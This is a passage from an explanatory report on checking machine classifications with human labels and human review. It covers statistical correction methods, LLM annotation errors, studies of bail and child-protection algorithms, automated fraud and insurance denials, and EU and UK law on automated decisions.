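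Without the reviewers, the older tool's recall rises to 97%, compared with 88% for the LLM. This comparison is not very informative either, because the older tool passed three-quarters of the collection (34,409 documents) to the team, and only about 9% of those were responsive by the expert's standard. The LLM flagged less than a quarter of the collection, and 29% of the documents it flagged were responsive.

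A conventional classifier that Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels was a better comparison for the LLM and roughly matched its results. Once the documents had been converted into numbers, the classifier took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware. The method comes from Cormack and Grossman's earlier work, so they have an interest in the result, and they tested it on a single, much-publicised dispute. The result is still good evidence that the choice of software mattered less here than who decided which documents were responsive. The expert and the junior reviewers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered responsive, which is typical of professional reviewers.

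### When to stop reading

In many reviews, the classifier ranks the unread documents, people read those at the top, and the classifier learns from their labels and ranks the rest again. This repeats until people stop reading, and the documents still unread become the discard pile.

One way to decide when to stop reviewing is to watch the yield, the share of recently read documents that are relevant. If only two of the last 500 were relevant, a lawyer may reasonably argue that further reading costs more than it is worth. But the yield reflects only documents the machine currently ranks highly, and the machine may rank a relevant document of an unfamiliar kind near the bottom.

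A statistical stopping rule adds a random sample of the unread documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite one by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which tests whether recall has reached a chosen target. Suppose a medical team is collecting every study of a treatment for a systematic review. It has found 380 relevant studies, has 6,000 documents left to read, and wants a recall of 95%. Recall is below the target if at least 21 relevant studies remain. In that case, the chance that a random sample of about 800 unread documents contains none of them is less than 5%, so the team can stop if it reads such a sample and finds no relevant studies. It should choose the sample size in advance, because repeating the test after every few documents until it passes makes a pass by luck more likely.

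The team can use a similar procedure to choose how much to discard. It fixes a list of thresholds beforehand and tests them in order, starting with the one that discards the fewest cases. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the overall risk of choosing a bad threshold is still 5%, however long the list. The team can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, so the overall risk is no greater than the risk of error in that single test.

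Even 95% recall leaves up to 20 studies out of the review in this example, and one of them could be a large trial that would change its conclusion. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing LLMs on this work, therefore recommends reporting "lost evidence", which is one minus recall. Teams that use an LLM in a real review should set the acceptable loss beforehand, justify it to the people who will rely on the review, and have a rule for escalating problems. They should also report how often the LLM gave no valid answer and what happened to those studies, because if the software treats an invalid answer as an exclusion, a relevant study can be dropped without being judged irrelevant.

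### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also begin by reviewing every case and review fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. The table adds the error rates each stage could rule out if the physician found no errors. The size of the weekly sample is an assumption.

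| Stage | Physician's role | Error rate still possible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample, here 20 | About 14% from any one week |

Each stage protects patients less than the one before. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, there will be about two errors among the first 100 patients, and the physician can stop them. There will be about eight among the next 400, but those patients will have their prescriptions before anyone checks them. After that, physicians will never see most of the errors.

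A perfect record over 500 patients cannot rule out rare, severe harm. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a serious reaction, there is only a 5% chance of seeing one in the first 500. The figures also assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches 60% of them, the 0.6% becomes 1%, and it could be much higher for errors that leave no trace in the record, such as missing an allergy the patient did not mention. The first 500 patients are also not a random sample of later ones.

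The weekly sample is the only check on later changes. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 5%. A sample of 20 would contain no errors 36% of the time, and the chance of having found none would not fall below 5% until the third week. That may be soon enough for a mild acne cream, but a drug with dangerous side effects would need larger samples or a longer first stage.

### Correcting a total

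An audit sample can also correct a count. Suppose a classifier marks 12% of a benefits office's 100,000 claims as fraudulent, and people label a random 1,000 of them.

| | People say fraud | People say no fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine says fraud | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| Machine says no fraud | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

In the sample, people found fraud in 9% of claims and the machine in 12.5%, so the machine's figure was 3.5 points too high. The corrected estimate applies this difference to the machine's figure for all the claims:

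12% + (9% − 12.5%) = 8.5%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is the machine's average over all cases plus the average human-minus-machine difference in the sample. It is right on average even if the machine is badly biased, because people measure the bias and the formula removes it. If the office reported only the human figure of 9%, it would probably overstate fraud slightly, because the sample happened to contain a higher share of machine-flagged cases than the full set (12.5% compared with 12%).

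The gain in precision depends on how often people and the machine disagree. The variance of the estimate is roughly

(variance of the machine's labels)/N + (variance of the human-minus-machine differences)/n

where N is the number of cases and n the number of human labels. Here they disagree on 75 of the 1,000 claims, or 7.5%, and the estimate is about as precise as 1,095 human labels would be without the machine. That is a poor return on 100,000 machine labels. If they disagreed on only 2% of claims, with errors evenly split between the two directions, the same 1,000 labels would be worth about 3,900.

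The basic formula gives the machine's labels full weight, which wastes information when the machine is mediocre. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) multiply those labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, so with enough data, adding the machine's labels cannot make the estimate less precise.

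With yes-or-no labels, this is almost the same as estimating the fraud rate separately for flagged and unflagged claims. In the sample, 56% of flagged claims and 2.3% of unflagged claims were fraudulent. Applying these rates to 12,000 flagged and 88,000 unflagged claims gives about 8,730 fraudulent claims, or 8.7% of the total. The estimate is now as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels, 1.5 times the equivalent number for the basic formula.

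### Unequal sampling and regressions

Researchers often want to know how a category varies between groups, for which they need a regression as well as an average. Design-based supervised learning handles this by giving each case a corrected value, which Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, write as

prediction + (1 if a person labelled the case, otherwise 0) × (human label − prediction)/(probability of selection)

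Researchers make the prediction with a model that they train on the human labels to estimate the right answer from the machine's label and other facts about a case. They train it in rounds, so that no case's own human label contributes to its prediction. They then run the regression on the corrected values.

These values can look absurd. If a claim has a prediction of 1, a human label of 0, and a 1% chance of selection, its corrected value is 1 − 1/0.01, or −99. The claim represents about 100 others, most of which nobody read. The corrected values are right only on average.

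Some cases can have a higher chance of selection than others, so people can read more of the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong. In Gligorić and colleagues' version, called confidence-driven inference, an LLM gives each case a label and a probability that the label is right. A second program learns from the human labels collected so far how the LLM's stated confidence relates to its actual errors, and gives cases with larger expected errors a higher chance of selection. An error in a case with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, and one in a case with a 0.5% chance counts 200 times. Confident cases must keep some chance of selection, or their errors drop out of the estimate, as they do under a review band.

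Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five questions about politeness, climate headlines and political bias in the news, using GPT-4o and 500 human labels. The estimates were as precise as if they had collected 30% to 319% more human labels. Sampling every case with equal probability and giving GPT-4o's labels full weight did much worse, ranging from a loss of 17% to a gain of 61%. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the choice of cases, because only the new method also adjusted the weight given to GPT-4o's labels.

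Estimates based on GPT-4o's labels alone were unreliable. Their 90% intervals should have contained the right answer 90% of the time, but the actual rate ranged from 0% to 90%. The worst result was for climate headlines, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on these than on the other subjects. That agreement was still only moderate, and the errors reversed the direction of the estimated relationship.

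### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this problem by having 18 LLMs label texts for 37 tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusion each LLM's labels gave with the one from human labels. They use "hacking" to mean that a researcher's choice of model or prompt changes the conclusion, intentionally or not.

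The larger models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Each figure is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time, while the usual standard allows 5%. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Someone willing to try every model and prompt could have produced a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

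High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. One task had an F1 of 96%, yet 16% of its conclusions were wrong. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. This is partly true by definition, since a tiny change in the data is enough to move them across the threshold.

When the researchers simply replaced some machine labels with human ones, 30% to 38% of null results still became false findings. The corrections lowered this rate, as their designers had promised. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But both methods missed far more real differences, in some cases by 60 percentage points. Discarding the machine labels and analysing 1,000 human ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

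Baumann and colleagues' advice to collect as many human labels as possible is sound, but their comparison probably understates how much corrected machine labels can add. In several of their datasets, 1,000 labels covered between 30% and 63% of all the texts, which left little for the machine to contribute. For a researcher with 100,000 texts, the same 1,000 labels would cover only 1%, so machine labels could add more. Random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time, but they also missed 93% of the real differences, and a method that finds very little will produce few false findings.

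The models in that study date from the GPT-4o generation. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. People labelled between 3% and 11% of the texts. For every model and dataset, the corrected estimates had typical errors 8% to 21% smaller than estimates from the same human labels alone.

On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected labels of all three models gave smaller errors than the corrected ones. Correction removes bias but adds noise from the small human sample, and when the model is good, the noise can be larger than the bias. A researcher cannot know whether it is without human labels to check against, and the uncorrected estimate has no valid margin of error.

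Labels from newer models can still produce false patterns. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), LLM labels made it appear that addressing someone as "you" caused online arguments to escalate. The distortion appeared on every forum tested, but not in conversations with chatbots. The paper recommends checking whether an LLM's errors vary with the structure being studied, and basing the reported result on human labels.

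### Imperfect human labels and machine probabilities

All these corrections assume the human labels are right. Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 cases to test what happens when they are not. Two people labelled a tenth of the cases and tended to mislabel the same difficult ones. When Chew and Williams used the majority label to correct a regression, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The estimate of the simple total was nearly unbiased because the human errors happened to cancel out, but its intervals were too narrow and contained the true total only 43% to 82% of the time.

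One solution uses an expert's labels to correct the ordinary human labels, which in turn correct the machine's. The expert labels a random sample of the human-labelled cases, and cases on which the two annotators disagreed are more likely to be chosen. The resulting intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Compared with using only the expert's labels, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%, except when the ordinary labels were so poor that they added almost nothing. The sample must include some cases on which the annotators agreed, because otherwise their shared mistakes would go uncorrected.

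If an expert could reasonably choose either label for a text, there may be no single correct total. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range of results that does not require every text to have one correct label. It also recommends using disagreement between LLMs to find difficult texts, so that researchers can clarify their instructions.

Wang and Li's improvement is to keep the probabilities behind an LLM's classifications, which takes almost no extra work. Researchers usually keep only the chosen category, so a text at 51% looks the same as one at 99%. Using the probabilities in the simple correction reduced errors by 3% to 21%. In design-based supervised learning, which already learns some of this information from the human labels, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%. That was enough to save roughly 6% to 12% of the human labels on news and protest reports,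 and less on online comments. The probabilities did not need to be well calibrated, because the human labels corrected them too. Without human labels, the probabilities helped in only five of nine comparisons.

### What a corrected total leaves unchanged

The benefits office in the example can now report that about 8.7% of its claims are fraudulent, but the classifier's 12,000 flags have not changed. Based on the sample, about 5,300 of those flags are on people who did nothing wrong, and the office has identified only 55 of those people. It has also identified 20 of the roughly 2,000 frauds that the classifier missed.

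The sample helps the office decide what to do next. Because 44% of flags are wrong, stopping payments on the basis of a flag alone would be indefensible, so somebody needs to read all 12,000 flagged claims first. Finding the missed frauds would mean reading the other 88,000 claims, about 44 for each fraud found, and the office might reasonably decide against it.

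## Human review of decisions about people

Once staff have read the 12,000 flagged claims, the benefits office needs to know whether their decisions are better than the classifier's. Breast screening programmes can check their readers' decisions against biopsy results and later diagnoses. Courts and child protection agencies often cannot do this, because their decisions affect the outcomes they would check against.

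### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases someone who then misses a court date, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of those released miss court or commit a new offence. Those 130 are known errors, but the number of people jailed needlessly could be anything from 0 to 170.

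It is hard to say whether an algorithm would do better than a judge, because it would have released some of the people the judge jailed, and no one can observe how they would have behaved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) find that, without assumptions about that behavior, their data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

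Recorded outcomes may reflect past bias. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other, so the arrest records show rates of 6% and 3%. A classifier trained on these records will score the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a reviewer who corrects for this will look less accurate when tested against the same records. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, notes that risk tools typically use age, which correlates with race in American criminal data.

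A risk score also predicts only what would happen if nobody intervened. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released, prevents some people from reoffending, makes no difference to others and may push a few into crime. A high score doesn't show whether bail would stop a defendant from reoffending.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

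Angelova and colleagues got around the missing outcomes in a study of a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The court's algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended jail for about 16% of them. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

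The court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, so they saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often all the defendants below that score would have missed court or been arrested again, including those other judges had jailed. They repeated this for many scores. They then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so that a judge who was merely more lenient would not look less accurate.

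On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify which ones did better than the algorithm, so a court could not simply let only the best judges overrule it.

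All the judges received the same kind of file, which included facts the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

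A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a judge decides better with risk scores than without them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed its first 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores with a recommendation, only when the case number was even. The judge released defendants without cash bail at almost the same rate with the scores (705 of 948) as without them (705 of 943).

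Random assignment also lets researchers measure the change in errors without knowing the total. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would return to court if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, the judge must be imposing needless bail on more of them. With the scores, the share of defendants who went free and then missed court rose by 0.2 percentage points. The share who went free and came back fell by 0.6 points, so needless bail rose by the same amount. Total errors therefore rose by about 0.8 points, well within what chance could produce.

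*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with slightly updated data and a fuller version of this method. It also found that the PSA's recommendations, if followed automatically, would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge did. The PSA was harsher than the judge. When the judge had not seen its recommendation and the two disagreed, the PSA favoured cash bail in 195 cases and the judge favoured it in 89.

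The algorithm did better than most judges in one place and worse than the judge in another, partly because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations without adjusting them, and a tool that ranks people well can still recommend bail too often. The Wisconsin trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

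The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made up their minds from a report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never had a prosecutor present.

The 2026 paper by Imai and colleagues covers 9,855 cases from a later trial in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA. When they could not see its recommendation, they imposed cash bail despite the PSA favouring release in 52.7% of all cases. Showing them the recommendation reduced that share to 46.1%, but they still rejected most recommendations to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that such tools have so far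 had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection workers with the wrong score

Workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that used family records to score each call from 1 to 20. It marked the highest-risk calls as "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A software fault miscalculated some of the records, so the displayed score was sometimes not the one the model should have given.

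De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to see whether workers followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived. Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. They did better when the fault had understated a family's risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

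The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, so they could pay little attention to a score and reach the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the software existed, and people who learn it with a score on the screen may never read the records as well. The 57% is less reassuring because workers investigated only about 45% of calls overall, so a software fault probably led them to investigate some families.

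### A trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years.

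Grimon and Mills tested the tool against hospital records, which neither the tool nor the social workers had. Foster care placement is a decision by the agency, so a tool tested against it could have scored well by repeating the agency's past decisions. They combined six hospital measures, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. Children whose teams could see the score had an index 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. Admissions with injuries fell by 21%, which was not quite statistically significant.

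This is the best field evidence that people and a classifier can work well together, but it is fragile. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the index, and none of the six fell significantly on its own. The largest effect, a 60% fall in the share of children with the most extreme levels of harm, comes from an analysis they did not plan. On the other hand, when a technical problem hid the score from some teams that should have seen it, the children did no better than those in the control group.

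The teams did not investigate more families, and they did not favour the ones with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. The software did not take that allegation into account, so it would give a low score to a child with no history even if a teacher had just reported sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Simulations suggest that the teams also did better than the tool would have alone, but the law did not allow the researchers to test this directly.

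The child protection workers seem to have benefited from information the machine lacked, but most of the bail judges used their extra information badly. An allegation of abuse bears directly on whether to send an investigator, but the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is little help in predicting whether a defendant will return to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that only a judge can see from noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Both can influence a reviewer, and the team discussions in Colorado may have helped to filter out the noise, since all five members had to agree.

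### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

A reviewer sees one case at a time, but discrimination often shows only across many. Suppose an AI recommends approving loans for 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 equally qualified women. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. To close the gap, a reviewer would have to accept ten more women or reject ten more men without knowing which ones the AI had got wrong.

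Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated. They followed the advice of both equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the ordinary AI's discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

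American participants in a University of Washington experiment behaved similarly. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. When a simulated AI favoured one group, the participants tended to favour it too. The decisions in both experiments had no real consequences. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

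Evidence from real decisions is mixed. In the Colorado trial, when the team could not see the risk score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. Showing the team the score seems to have almost eliminated this gap, although the size of the effect is very uncertain because the whole sample contained only 170 Black children. In Allegheny County, racial differences in investigations changed little.

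De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after judges began to use risk scores. Judges overrode the scores of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more. A court that checks only its algorithm for bias would miss this, so it also has to compare final decisions and overrides across groups.

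### Review that was absent or nominal

The reviewers in these studies all looked at the case, but in October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that could accuse a claimant of fraud and decide the accusation with no person involved. It compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and it could spread those wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Somebody who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been earning while claiming.

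MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it could determine that they had committed fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making wholly automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. It found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between them does not measure the value of human review. But with 44% of findings wrong, staff involvement was not enough to protect claimants. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by the system could seek damages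 from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement.

At the health insurer Cigna, doctors approved claim denials proposed by a system called PxDx. The system compared each bill for certain tests and procedures with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system queued the claim for denial, and a company doctor could sign off on a whole batch without opening the patients' files. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

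Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may have to pay for it. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to continue, without finding that Cigna broke the law.

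### What reviewers need

These cases suggest four working conditions for review, and time is the easiest to check. An organisation can work out how long a proper reading takes and compare that with its logs. One Cigna doctor reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in a month. At three minutes each, reading them would take 3,000 hours, but a month has at most 744, so the doctor could not have read them all properly.

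Reviewers also need information that the classifier did not have, or at least the original records behind its score. The Allegheny workers could catch the effects of a software fault because they still had access to the correct records. A Michigan official who saw only the calculated weekly wages could not have known that the claimant had stopped work in January. For a fraud flag, the most useful information is often the claimant's explanation, so the office has to ask for it in a way that reaches the person.

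Authority means that a reviewer can change the outcome without unusual effort. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but not to accept one. Workers still rejected about a third of these labels, so review remained meaningful despite the extra step. But the step made it easier to open a needless investigation than to skip a necessary one. That may be right for child abuse, where a missed case can be fatal. In a fraud office, the same design would make it easier to accuse an innocent claimant than to clear one.

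The last condition, that reviewers suffer no penalty for disagreeing, is the hardest to secure because the penalty may come from outside the organisation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that these recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice can share the blame. By the same logic, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice takes all the blame if something goes wrong.

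Elections seem to affect how judges use algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the pressure sent more people to jail without clearly making the public safer.

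Financial incentives can create a similar pressure in health insurance. In January 2026, the US government began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, should cover certain treatments. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage. But the government pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who refuse more often. The pilot penalises inappropriate denials, but the penalties may not offset this incentive if too few of those denials are detected.

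### Appeals as a form of review

An appeal involves someone who has a reason to look for a mistake, and it often adds new evidence, but it reaches only the decisions that somebody contests. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. In the insurance plans sold on the federal marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

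The 81.7% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 117 and won 96. If every successful appeal revealed a mistake, at least 96 refusals were wrong. Any number of the 883 that nobody appealed could also have been wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between about 10% and 98%.

The success rate depends heavily on who appeals. The table gives two imaginary insurers that each refuse 1,000 requests.

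| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 130 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 91 | 91 |
| Correct refusals | 870 | 500 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 26 | 26 |
| Appeals that succeed | 78% | 78% |

Insurer B makes almost four times as many mistakes, but the appeal figures are identical because 70% of people wrongly refused by Insurer A appeal, compared with only 18% at Insurer B. A lower appeal rate might mean that patients are too ill to appeal, do not know they can, or have doctors with no time to help. Some appeals also succeed even though the first decision was not a mistake, because the doctor has since supplied a missing document.

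Families made this faulty inference in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that the company reversed, but also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, from which we could infer almost nothing about the other 9,980 denials. UnitedHealth replied that the software guides carers and does not make coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge let the families' contract claims go ahead without deciding whether the software was accurate.

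A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate because it includes patients who never appealed. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample predates the newest AI tools and may not represent refusals today, but an insurer could repeat this kind of audit every few months.

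## What the law requires of human review

Legislators have tried in two ways to prevent failures like those at Michigan's unemployment agency. Some laws restrict decisions that machines make alone, which forces courts and regulators to decide when a person has really taken part. Others require organisations to build and staff their systems so that people can oversee them.

### Decisions made without a person

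Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

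Human review matters at two points in the law. If a person takes part in the decision, the rule may not apply to it. Where the rule does apply, later review by a person is one of the safeguards it requires. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, explains both points for the UK's version of the law. The exemption gives organisations an awkward incentive to add an employee who approves whatever the machine proposes, since that is the cheapest way to escape the rule.

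The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

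The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU resolved this by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties under Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender, according to Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

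The court set no threshold for "strongly", and the rate of agreement is a poor guide to how much staff rely on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have followed the scores, or they may have read the payslips and found that 95 applicants could not afford the loan. The bank could test this by hiding the score on a random set of these files. If staff still refused about 95%, the score would be making little difference, but if they refused 60%, it would be changing the outcome in about a third of the cases.

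### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK loosened its version of these rules on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions, provided it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

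The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to employers that used software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated.

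In the ICO's example, software rates applicants red, amber or green, and a manager has access to everyone's answers. The manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. These rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. Managers or psychologists helped to design the scoring, but that doesn't count as human involvement in the decisions because they did it long before these people applied.

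The same recruitment process can therefore give real human review to the applicants it accepts and none to those it rejects. An employer that wrongly believes its human involvement is meaningful will also see no need for the safeguards, so its rejected applicants may get neither. The ICO now expects employers to provide one or the other for every candidate.

Ministers can change by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Before the bill became law, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that this power could let a government waive restrictions where people have no practical way to influence a new technology.

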